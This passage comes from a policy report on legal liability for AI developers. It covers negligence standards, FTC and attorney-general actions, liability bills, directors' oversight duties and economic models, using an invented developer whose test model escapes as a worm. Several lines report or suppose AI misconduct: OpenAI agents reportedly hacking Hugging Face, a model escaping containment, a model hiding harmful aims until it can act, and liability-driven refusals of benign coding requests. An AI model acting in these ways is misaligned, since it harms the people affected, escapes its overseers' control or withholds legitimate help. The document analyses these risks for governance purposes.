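Courts could judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of their profession. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of thought is not negligent, even if most doctors disagree with it. Choi thinks this standard arguably suits AI better for now, since methods are changing quickly. Experts would still have to testify about what developers normally do, and courts would still treat obviously unacceptable practices as negligent.

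But custom could protect Larkfield. If no developer has independent staff check its test machines, the company can say it did what every other developer does. Under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, a jury could still find the whole industry careless. The choice between the two standards matters most for precautions that developers have not yet adopted, which include many of the arrangements reformers want.

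Choi also considers who would pay. If AI engineers remain ordinary employees, their employer shares liability for their carelessness within the scope of their jobs, so it has a strong reason to buy insurance and defend them. The employer also has a reason to outsource. Larkfield, for example, could hire a contractor to set up its test machines and blame the contractor if a worm escapes.

### Suits and inquiries by public authorities

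Public authorities can also sue, and some want more than money. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. In September he asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. His motion cites OpenAI's disclosures about security incidents, including one in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the court grants the request, the lawsuit will have created something close to a governance duty, though only for OpenAI.

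On 14 October a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The same day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

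The inquiry covers the whole industry, including METR, an independent research group that both companies used to analyse safety incidents involving their agents. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company. Anthropic told prospective investors that the inquiry could impose significant costs and lead to changes to its models' design.

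Unlike the owner of an infected computer, the FTC can demand internal documents before anyone sues, which removes part of the evidence problem. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also said that reviews of the companies' logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, a developer would find it harder to describe an incident as unforeseeable behaviour by the model.

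The FTC's powers are better suited to false safety claims than to unsafe testing. If Larkfield advertised its tests as securely isolated when nobody had checked, the agency could investigate whether it had deceived its customers. If Larkfield made no such claim and a worm escaped from an internal test, the agency would probably have to show that the practice was unfair to consumers. That could be difficult when most of the victims are hospitals and other businesses.

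### Ways to strengthen the claim

Legislators can make any of these steps easier for claimants. The main proposals change different ones.

| Measure | Status | What becomes easier | What claimants must still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Developers cannot defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Carelessness or a defect, causation and injury |
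| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Published July 2026 for legislators to adopt | No proof of carelessness or a defect | Catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model |
| AI LEAD Act | Proposed in the US Senate in 2025 | AI systems count as products under federal law | For example, an unsafe design or inadequate warning that caused the harm |
| EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Due to apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Software counts as a product, and courts can order disclosure and sometimes presume a defect | Damage, plus a defect and causation unless the court presumes them |
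| EU's AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Courts could have presumed that a developer's fault led to the AI's output | Fault and damage |

AB 316 removes the argument that Choi considered weak. Developers can still dispute foreseeability or blame a user, so the statute would do little for the claimants in the Florida State University cases even if California law applied. It may matter more as agents take longer sequences of actions without supervision, because defendants would otherwise be tempted to make the argument more often.

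Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) goes much further. It compares frontier development to blasting or storing explosives, and its model bill would make developers strictly liable when a model causes a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over any 12 months. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are powerful enough to cause such harm.

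Every frontier developer in the chain would be liable for the whole loss and could recover a share from the others. Companies that deploy the models, and their users, would be exempt. A developer could not use a contract to make its customers cover its liability, a practice the institute says now pushes costs onto smaller firms. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let others run and alter the model, would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, so claimants would still have to argue over whether a catastrophe was reasonably foreseeable.

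Under this bill, the hospitals would have to trace the worm to Larkfield's model and show that the total harm crossed a threshold. A worm that caused $800 million in property damage but did not harm critical infrastructure would not meet that threshold, so its victims would still have to prove negligence. The bill keeps existing claims available for that reason.

Petrin doubts that strict liability suits AI in general, because the danger varies so much with the application. He accepts that narrow versions may be appropriate, and the institute's restriction to catastrophes partly meets his objection. Choi argues that strict liability encourages a company to use its superior knowledge of how to avoid harm, but a developer may not know of any affordable way to do so. The liability then works as a penalty on releasing the model. Choi acknowledges that people who think AI is not ready for release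 may want such a penalty.

The product liability measures help with a different kind of accident. The AI LEAD Act would settle the dispute over whether something like ChatGPT is a product. The European directive does much the same for software. It also makes defects easier to prove, because a court can presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital company could not. A developer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive probably would not cover an unreleased model that escaped during a test.

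The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have been closer to what Larkfield's victims need. It covered claims based on fault, so they would not have had to prove that a product was defective, and it would have helped them connect a proven failure of care to what an AI system did. Without it, they depend on national negligence law, which differs between member states.

None of these measures makes a bankrupt company able to pay. One proposal to address that problem is punitive damages for near misses. Illinois's SB 3444 would instead weaken liability by giving developers a defence against it.

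### How liability reaches directors and officers

When Larkfield pays damages, its shareholders lose money. A shareholder can then bring a derivative suit, which is a suit against the directors on the company's behalf for causing the loss. Any award goes to the company, so the hospitals receive none of it directly.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts set out directors' duty of oversight in the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors and officers must set up a suitable system of internal controls and act on the information it produces. The threshold for liability is very high. Petrin writes that managers are largely protected unless they "utterly" failed to set up controls or "consciously" failed to monitor them.

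*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders can sometimes meet this standard. The case arose after contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell led to deaths. Delaware's supreme court let the claim proceed because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the risk most central to the business. A lower Delaware court applied this reasoning to Boeing's directors in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it. The directors settled the case, and their insurers paid the settlement.

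By analogy, containing dangerous models is central to Larkfield's business, so its directors would be at some risk of liability if they had never arranged to hear about containment. If they instead received the proposal for an isolation team, discussed it for an hour and turned it down, they would probably be safe, because Delaware courts rarely second-guess an informed business decision made in good faith. The duty pushes a board to set up channels for bad news but does much less to make the board act wisely on that news.

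Governance statutes could make it easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to oversee safety. Blue Bell and Boeing were both subject to detailed safety regulation, so shareholders could point to legal obligations that the board should have been monitoring. Laws such as SB 53 give AI developers similar obligations.

Negligent directors seldom pay damages personally. Delaware allows a company's charter to release directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. This is one reason shareholders present their cases as failures of oversight, which Delaware treats as disloyalty. A company can also reimburse managers for legal costs, and for damages owed to outsiders, if they acted in good faith. It generally cannot reimburse them for a judgment in a derivative suit, but insurance can cover that.

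Victims can also sue a manager directly. Wan's parents sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as well as the company. Larkfield's head of research could be sued if her own carelessness contributed to an escape, but her employer or its insurer would normally pay. Legislators who want a manager to bear the cost have to create a separate penalty.

### Petrin's argument from the outside in

Delaware's standard requires directors to have controls but doesn't specify what an AI developer's controls should cover. Petrin argues that suits by outsiders are already making this clearer. For example, once courts have let claims proceed over chatbots and suicide, a chatbot maker's directors cannot easily say that the danger never occurred to them. The same cases indicate that directors should consider physical, mental and economic harm before release, and keep monitoring afterwards.

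After a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms that harmed a user, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked how the companies' boards would respond. Delaware law does not let directors ignore a clear warning, and few warnings are clearer than a verdict against their own company. A verdict against a competitor might also count, although directors could argue that their own product was different.

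On this view, liability can improve internal governance even when no director pays damages, because each suit adds to what a careful board should know. But this works only after accidents have happened and courts have explained what the company did wrong. The settlement in *Garcia* ended the case before the court could fully explain this. Boards would have no earlier case to learn from before the first catastrophe of a new kind, and Petrin accepts that managers are less likely to have breached their duties when a harm was hard to anticipate.

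Managers may also face liability when they use AI to supervise AI. Suppose Larkfield's directors read only an AI-written summary of the test results. Delaware lets directors rely in good faith on certain human experts, but Petrin says this protection does not extend to AI tools. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* (2026), Australia's Federal Court said that directors may use AI to help them understand board papers, provided they still exercise their own judgment, but urged caution about substituting AI summaries for careful reading.

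Petrin expects the emphasis on personal judgment to weaken as AI systems take over more decisions and investigators find fewer human mistakes behind accidents. He wants courts to ask whether the company as a whole met an objective standard of care. Some American courts have moved in this direction by combining the knowledge of several employees to establish what a company knew. Managers would be responsible for seeing that the company had sound systems and controls, and their personal part in a particular decision would matter much less.

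This partly conflicts with Choi's wish to examine the people who build AI, although both would have a court study how Larkfield organised its testing. Choi would question the head of research about her refusal, while Petrin would ask why Larkfield's procedures let one person with an interest in an early release decide alone. Petrin's approach would probably suit the hospitals, which need the company's money more than hers. But it would give her less personal reason to fund the team, especially if Larkfield could not pay for the damage.

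## When is liability enough in theory, and when are duties needed?

Victims' compensation and Larkfield's incentive to be careful both depend on the company's ability to pay. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) treats ability to pay as one of four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. The others are who knows more about the risk, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. Shavell had in mind rules that prescribe precautions, whereas a governance duty prescribes how a company decides on them, but most of his comparison still applies.

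### Shavell's four factors

Liability lets the company choose its own precautions, so it works best when the company knows more than the regulator does. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how that harm varies across companies. The regulator therefore sets one standard to suit the average risk. Companies that pose little danger then spend too much on safety, and the most dangerous ones spend too little.

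A uniform standard is less of a problem in frontier AI, because officials could examine five to ten developers one by one. They would still know less than each developer about its own models, and it is unclear how far they could catch up. But officials may know things that a developer doesn't. Shavell gives medical and ecological expertise as examples from other fields. In AI, officials might have intelligence about people trying to build weapons, or reports of incidents at competitors.

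Someone who causes harm may avoid being sued because the harm is hard to trace, appears years later, or is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing. Developers partly control how easily harm can be traced to them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) compares two ways of releasing a model. If users reach it through the developer's servers, logs may show who used it for a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Fear of lawsuits can therefore encourage developers to publish weights, which is the riskier kind of release.

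Regulation costs money every year, even if nothing goes wrong, whereas courts get involved only after someone is hurt. In Shavell's extreme case, proper care removes the danger completely, so nobody sues and liability costs nothing to run. He returned to the point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). Liability's cost advantage matters most when officials would have to inspect thousands of harmless businesses. There are few frontier developers, and each could cause enormous damage, so inspecting them would probably cost little compared with the losses it might prevent.

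Shavell thinks these factors roughly explain existing law. If you chop down a tree and it hits your neighbour's garage, you know the tree better than any official could, your neighbour knows whom to sue, and you can probably pay. Nuclear accidents and asbestos are different because the losses can exceed a company's assets and, with asbestos, victims may struggle to show what made them ill. Frontier developers could cause both kinds of harm. If a chatbot gives one user dangerous advice, the victim is identifiable and the developer has the money to compensate them, but an escaped model could do more damage than any company could pay for.

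### A precaution that the company would skip

Suppose a precaution would cost Larkfield $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.02%. The expected benefit to society is 0.08% of $1 trillion, or $800 million a year, which is four times the cost. But Larkfield has only $50 billion to lose, so its own expected benefit is 0.08% of $50 billion, or $40 million a year. Because that is less than the precaution costs, Larkfield skips it.

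Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a company will treat liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level, and *h* is the harm. A company facing strict liability minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is what the company has to lose. The worked case assumes *q* is 1. If victims had only a 50% chance of suing, the precaution would be worth $20 million to Larkfield.

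Liability alone induces the precaution only if the company has at least $250 billion to lose ($200 million divided by 0.08%). Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, increasing the harm doesn't change this threshold. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the precaution would be worth $8 billion a year to society but still only $40 million to Larkfield.

A company's stake can include the future profits its shareholders would lose in bankruptcy, so a very valuable developer might pass the test with much less than $250 billion in cash. But it would pass only for precautions this cheap. A company with $300 billion at stake would refuse to pay $400 million for the same reduction in risk, although society would gain twice that.

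The threshold falls to $200 billion under negligence, because sufficient care removes Larkfield's liability. The precaution then saves the company the full 0.10% of its stake, whereas under strict liability Larkfield would still be exposed to the remaining 0.02% risk.

| What the company has to lose | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does it buy the $200 million precaution? |
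|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $40 million | $50 million | No |
| $225 billion | $180 million | $225 million | Only under negligence |
| $300 billion | $240 million | $300 million | Yes |

This assumes that courts would find the company careless if it skipped the precaution, but not if it took it. Ramakrishnan uses the difference to defend negligence against Weil's preference for strict liability. He adds that under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that following best practice offers some protection from bankruptcy.

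One of Ramakrishnan's examples shows how limited the advantage can be. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million on a basic safety programme that leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, $50 million to cut that chance to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives it a significant incentive to choose the better programmes. With the basic programme, the developer's expected liability is $50 million, or 1% of its assets. To avoid that liability, it would pay an extra $40 million for the middle programme, but not an extra $190 million for the best one. If courts demanded the best programme, keeping the basic one and risking a lawsuit would cost it less, unless it expected some credit for the middle one.

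Liability can even make a company in trouble more reckless. If Larkfield has caused an accident and expects a judgment larger than its assets, a second accident would cost it almost nothing more, while a hurried release might earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan fears that a developer in this position would race even faster, though a negligence rule might restrain it a little, since a jury could hold the later recklessness against it.

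### Insurance, other people's money and direct rules

Compulsory insurance would in principle solve Larkfield's problem. An insurer covering the whole $1 trillion would have to charge about $1 billion a year without the precaution and $200 million with it, so Larkfield would save $800 million in premiums by spending $200 million. But this works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. If it can't, the premium will be the same either way, and Larkfield will be less careful than before because its own assets are no longer at risk. Insurers can inspect equipment more easily than they can judge how well a company trains its staff, and many of the arrangements that matter at Larkfield are more like training than equipment. The insurance industry may also be unable to offer that much cover, as Anthropic has warned its investors.

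Lawmakers could instead require developers to have a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that this would also exclude companies that are willing to pay for the losses they can expect to cause, because they couldn't pay for the worst case. Lawmakers could also make a parent company or major shareholder liable along with the developer. If a backer with $200 billion shared Larkfield's liability and could influence its testing, the two together would have just enough at stake to want the precaution.

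A rule requiring the precaution works regardless of what Larkfield owns, as long as officials know what to require. Even then, a 0.02% yearly chance of catastrophe remains. Society's expected loss from it is $200 million a year, but Larkfield's is only $10 million. The rule doesn't make Larkfield pay for the difference, so the company might go ahead with a project whose benefits don't justify the remaining danger.

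Strict liability would make a company with enough money pay for this remaining risk. Weil thinks negligence liability would not, because courts rarely ask whether a careful defendant should have engaged in the activity at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He expects juries to take a similar view of a developer that releases a dangerous model and then says nobody could have made it safer.

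He also worries that strict liability would discourage useful work. A developer would pay for all the harm its model does, while much of the benefit would go to other people. The developer might therefore have its model refuse to write code that a few users could misuse, even if nearly everyone who asked had a good purpose. Weil and Shavell would use subsidies to reward the wider benefits. But a general subsidy for AI development would not change the developer's reasons for refusing those requests, and Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could run a scheme precise enough to do so.

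### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming 2027), Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still have the money. Courts would impose punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, after a smaller accident that shows the developer was also risking a catastrophe.

Suppose Larkfield's precaution also cuts the yearly chance of a smaller, related accident from 1.0% to 0.2%. If the company had to pay $25 billion for each such accident, which it could afford, the reduction of 0.8 percentage points would save it an average of $200 million a year. This would justify the precaution even if Larkfield ignored the catastrophe.

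Even with punitive damages, Larkfield would not take every precaution that society should want. It would value this one at the full $800 million only if each smaller accident cost it $100 billion, which is twice what it has. Even if an accident of either kind took everything it owned, Larkfield would spend at most $440 million a year on the precaution. That is 11 times what it would spend without punitive damages, but it would still reject a version that cost $600 million.

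The remedy also assumes that measures that prevent the smaller accidents will prevent the catastrophe too. Larkfield might find a $50 million filter that stops the smaller accidents just as well but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 0.10%. Larkfield would then avoid the same damages for a quarter of the price. A court would have to know which accidents indicate a larger danger and reserve the heaviest awards for those.

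Some dangers may produce no smaller accidents. If a model hid its harmful aims until it could achieve them, courts would have nothing to punish beforehand. When smaller accidents are possible, the remedy can work even if none happens before the catastrophe, because Larkfield only has to expect that it would pay if one did.

Courts would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never occurred. If a jury thought the chance of catastrophe was a tenth of the true figure, it might award a tenth of the right amount, and it could not detect the error from the accident before it. Existing law is another obstacle. American courts generally award punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights, and turning down an expensive precaution may not qualify. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten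 or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $100 million in damage, a $25 billion payment would be 250 times the loss. Legislators could relax the outrageous-conduct requirement but could not simply override a constitutional limit.

Finally, a company that owes $25 billion for every warning accident has a powerful reason to make sure nobody hears about one.

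### Why a liable company may prefer not to look

Arlen and Kraakman examined a similar problem with employee wrongdoing. A company that monitors its staff deters some wrongdoing, but it also uncovers wrongdoing that outsiders would have missed. Under strict corporate liability, the company pays for whatever wrongdoing is discovered, so monitoring can increase the amount it pays.

Suppose Larkfield's engineers break safety law ten times a year and the authorities discover one violation in ten. The company pays one penalty a year. It then hires monitors, and violations fall to four a year, but the monitors' records lead the authorities to two of them. Larkfield now pays two penalties a year, plus the monitors' salaries, even though it has cut its violations by more than half. Doubling the penalty would double the amount it could save in penalties by getting rid of the monitors. Arlen and Kraakman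 therefore favour making the penalty depend partly on whether the company monitored its staff, investigated and reported what it found.

Ramakrishnan extends the worry from past wrongdoing to risks that nobody yet understands. A developer's test report could help victims prove that its model was capable of causing their injuries, and could expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the danger. Developers are therefore tempted not to test. Makers of chemicals and cars face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan finds the temptation especially troubling in AI because the public depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, and he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

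He and van der Merwe had earlier suggested strict liability as a possible cure, but he now thinks it would be a partial one at best. Juries would still award higher damages if evidence showed that the company knew about a danger. Strict liability also makes evidence about causation more damaging, because once victims have proved that the model harmed them, the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Under negligence, a failure to test can itself count as carelessness, which gives the company some reason to test.

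Testing can also help a defendant. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its reply, OpenAI said it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health. A company that expects good results therefore has a reason to test and keep the records. But companies are also tempted to skip the tests that seem likely to go badly, which are the ones the public most needs. Theory alone can't establish which effect is larger.

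Under a duty to test, the isolation team's reports would exist whether or not Larkfield's lawyers wanted them. Larkfield could still ask the team easy questions, so the duty would work better if someone independent checked the tests.

### How much agreement each route needs

Weil argues that liability is especially useful when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Before requiring Larkfield's $200 million precaution, legislators have to decide that the risk justifies the cost. Someone who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.10% will support the rule, but someone who puts it at 0.001%, and expects the precaution to remove four-fifths of that risk, will see a benefit of only $8 million. Weil expects politics to amplify such disputes and produce rules that are too weak or too strict.

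Legislators can agree on liability even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is, because what developers pay depends on the injuries that actually occur. The more dangerous a legislator thinks AI is, the more they should expect developers to pay. Liability also gives developers a continuing reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of, whereas under a fixed rule they gain little by doing more than it requires.

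This is persuasive for harms that are common and small enough for companies to pay for. But a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 0.1% happens on average once in a thousand years, and the company could not pay for it anyway. Until then, Larkfield acts on its own estimate of the danger. If its managers think the precaution removes only a tenth as much risk as it does, they will value it at $4 million rather than $40 million. Under liability, the people who want to release the model settle any disagreement about that estimate.

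In an extension of Shavell's model, companies that underestimate a danger the regulator understands take even less care, which strengthens the case for regulation. Liability alone may be enough if they overestimate the danger. Punitive damages for smaller accidents would still leave room for disagreement about the risk, because a jury would have to decide how likely a catastrophe had been.

Weil's objection is also weaker against governance duties than against rules that prescribe particular safeguards. Legislators need to agree that a danger is serious before they can sensibly require a $200 million precaution. But they need only agree that it is worth investigating to require developers to test for it, let outsiders check the tests, and report the results to the board.

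Ramakrishnan once held a view closer to Weil's. In a *Wall Street Journal* article in September 2024, he wrote that prescriptive rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and he recommended relying on tort law. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent parties the power to check that they do so before anyone is harmed.

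### Models that use both

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Under the combined approach, companies must meet a minimum standard of care and pay for any harm they cause. The standard makes companies take some care when they would otherwise take too little, and liability leads the more dangerous ones to do more than the minimum. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability, which saves the safest companies some unnecessary expense.

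In the working paper's numerical example, each company would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident, with every amount in that range equally likely. If the regulator could use only a standard, it would require each company to spend $86.12 on care.

| Company's assets | Chance that victims sue | Best standard alongside liability | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Both |
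| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Both |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | Regulation is enough |

In the first case, the standard affects only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, and the others spend more than $70 because they fear being sued. In the last case, liability is so weak that no company does more than the standard requires. Adding liability there does no damage, but it doesn't make anyone more careful. Liability alone is best only when victims always sue and companies can always pay.

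Larkfield's $50 billion is 5% of the harm in a $1 trillion catastrophe, a far worse ratio than any in the table. The model suggests that the standard for precautions against that catastrophe should be as demanding as it would be without liability. For accidents that Larkfield could pay for, the model suggests a modest minimum standard combined with liability. The same developer could therefore need strict rules about containing dangerous models and much lighter ones about everyday errors.

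The economic model makes regulation look easier than it is, because it represents care as a single amount of money that officials can set and check. Nobody can yet put such a figure on the care needed to contain a dangerous AI system. A governance duty partly avoids this problem by making the company work out what care is needed, but officials then have to judge whether it did so honestly.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a reason to use both liability and regulation that does not depend on bankruptcy. In their model, companies face negligence suits but are unsure how much care courts will require, so some may take too little care and others too much. A minimum standard can correct the shortfall, and as in Shavell's model, the regulator can set it lower than if there were no liability. Their argument applies even to a developer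 that could pay for all the harm it causes, because no court has yet decided how a careful company would isolate its test machines.

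## How do firms respond when their liability changes?

In Shavell's models, a company responds to liability by deciding how much to spend on care, but real companies have other options. If a new law made Larkfield, the invented developer, more likely to pay for damage from an escaped worm, the company could fund its isolation team, run fewer dangerous tests, or move the testing into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. All three would reduce the damages Larkfield expects to pay, but moving the testing would not make the hospitals any safer.

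Economists study these responses through natural experiments, in which a change in the law affects some companies and not others. They compare how the two groups change over the same period. If pollution falls by 10% at the affected plants and by 4% at the rest, they attribute the difference of six percentage points to the law. This method is reliable only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the new law. Much of the best evidence comes from pollution and small aircraft, because American agencies have kept detailed records of both for decades.

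### Parents of polluting subsidiaries

If a subsidiary goes bankrupt, its parent company normally loses only what it invested. This limit matters a lot for toxic waste, because American law makes the owners and operators of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, and cleaning up a site on the federal priority list costs $43 million on average.

Until 1998, federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution if the subsidiary couldn't. In some regions, the parent was liable as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In others, it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

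The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in some regions and changed little in the others. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained protection. They measured ground pollution, which the clean-up law mainly targets, and compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes is an unlikely explanation.

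Akey and Appel also examined why the plants polluted more. Output and employment hardly changed, so higher production does not explain the increase. Instead, the plants cut back on precaution. They reported fewer new measures to reduce waste by modifying equipment or the production process, with declines of 15% to 35% depending on the estimate.

Companies report their own emissions, although the government audits some of the figures and can penalise false reports. Nearly 85% of the entries record no ground pollution, and the estimated percentage change can depend on how researchers handle so many zeros. Akey and Appel got similar results with another method. A more basic limit is that *Bestfoods* weakened liability, and a company that stops buying cleaner equipment when its liability falls may not start again as quickly when liability rises.

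### Clean-up duties that survive bankruptcy

Bankruptcy can also free a company from clean-up costs, because a company that reorganises can cancel many of its debts and American courts had often treated clean-up orders as debts. In 2008 a federal court ruled otherwise in *United States v. Apex Oil*. The government had sued under a hazardous waste statute that let it demand a clean-up but not money. The court held that there was no debt to cancel, so the reorganised company had to clean up its predecessor's pollution. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, agreed in 2009.

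Lenders had reason to worry, because a bankrupt borrower would now have to pay for the clean-up before repaying them. Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, found that companies operating only in the Seventh Circuit cut toxic releases at their sites by 12% to 30%, mainly by disposing of waste more safely, according to NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*. Many of their lenders also wrote stricter terms on toxic waste into their loans. This is unusually direct evidence of liability changing how companies are supervised, although the supervisors were lenders and not the companies' own boards.

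Ohlrogge used only 55 companies, as Laura Starks noted in comments on a later study of the same ruling. That study, *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2025), covers 563 listed companies across the country. It concentrates on companies close to bankruptcy and compares those that emitted a lot of the relevant chemicals with those that emitted little. After the ruling, the heavy polluters paid more to borrow, took more steps to prevent pollution and emitted less of those chemicals. Their emissions of other chemicals did not change.

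Starks questioned the nationwide sample, since the ruling bound courts only in the Seventh Circuit. Chen and colleagues reply that the affected companies' bonds and shares lost value throughout the country, which suggests that investors expected other courts to follow. If they are right, companies elsewhere changed their behaviour too, and comparing against them would understate Ohlrogge's effect. The ruling's effect is also hard to separate from that of the financial crisis, because the first ruling came in July 2008, weeks before the worst of the crisis, when lenders were becoming wary of weak companies for many other reasons. The best answer to this concern is that emissions of other chemicals stayed steady.

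Reducing liability had the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues describe work by Bellon (2021) on a 1996 law that made lenders in one region less likely to have to pay for their borrowers' pollution. Companies then polluted more, broke environmental rules more often, and took fewer steps to prevent either.

Companies can become more careless without any change in the law. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) followed about 350 companies that had permits to release limited amounts of pollution into public waterways and later went bankrupt. They exceeded their limits 50% more often as bankruptcy approached, but their compliance returned to its earlier level after they filed. According to NYU Law, Ohlrogge's explanation is that shareholders control a company before bankruptcy and may have little left to lose, whereas creditors gain influence afterwards and still have money at stake.

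Regulation failed here as well as liability. The companies had to obey numerical limits that applied before anyone was harmed, but they broke those limits more often as their money ran out. A regulator that relies on fines has much the same problem with a nearly bankrupt company as a victim who sues it.

### Insurance that charges for risk

Petrol stations keep fuel in underground tanks, which can rust and leak into drinking water. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required most owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that provided this cover for a flat fee. Such funds typically charged about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or decades-old bare steel.

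By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims. From July 1995, tank owners in Michigan had to buy private insurance, and their premiums depended on their tanks' condition.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the three states over 14 years. The share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to its neighbours. They estimate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million in clean-up costs.

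The premiums help explain why. In 2004 one large insurer charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. A past leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%. Some insurers also encouraged owners to hire particular outside firms for leak detection and maintenance.

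Owners responded mainly by closing or replacing tanks that were likely to leak. Replacing a tank is a precaution, but closing one can mean that the station sells less fuel or shuts down. The 20% figure includes both responses, so it doesn't show how much safer the remaining stations became.

Only one state changed its system, so the estimate could reflect something else peculiar to Michigan. Michigan's tanks were already older, with a median age of 14 years in 1990, compared with 11 in Illinois and 10 in Indiana. A federal deadline for rust protection in December 1998 may therefore have forced more of Michigan's owners to act. Owners with private insurance also had a new reason to hide leaks, because a claim would raise their premiums. Yin and colleagues think concealment was rare. Hiding a suspected leak could bring penalties of $11,000 a day, inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's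 sites each year, and buyers usually tested the ground before they bought a station.

Careless owners began to pay higher premiums before anything leaked, even though their legal liability to their neighbours had not changed. Many stations were small businesses that could not have paid for a serious leak, but a higher premium affected them immediately. It helped that the insurer could set most of the premium from easily checked facts, such as a tank's age and material.

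### Aircraft makers and pilots

Research on aviation seems to show the reverse of the pollution studies. American makers of small aircraft could once be sued over any plane they had ever built, including planes from the 1930s. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes because of this liability. In 1994 Congress ended product liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old, which made up about 65% of the fleet at the time.

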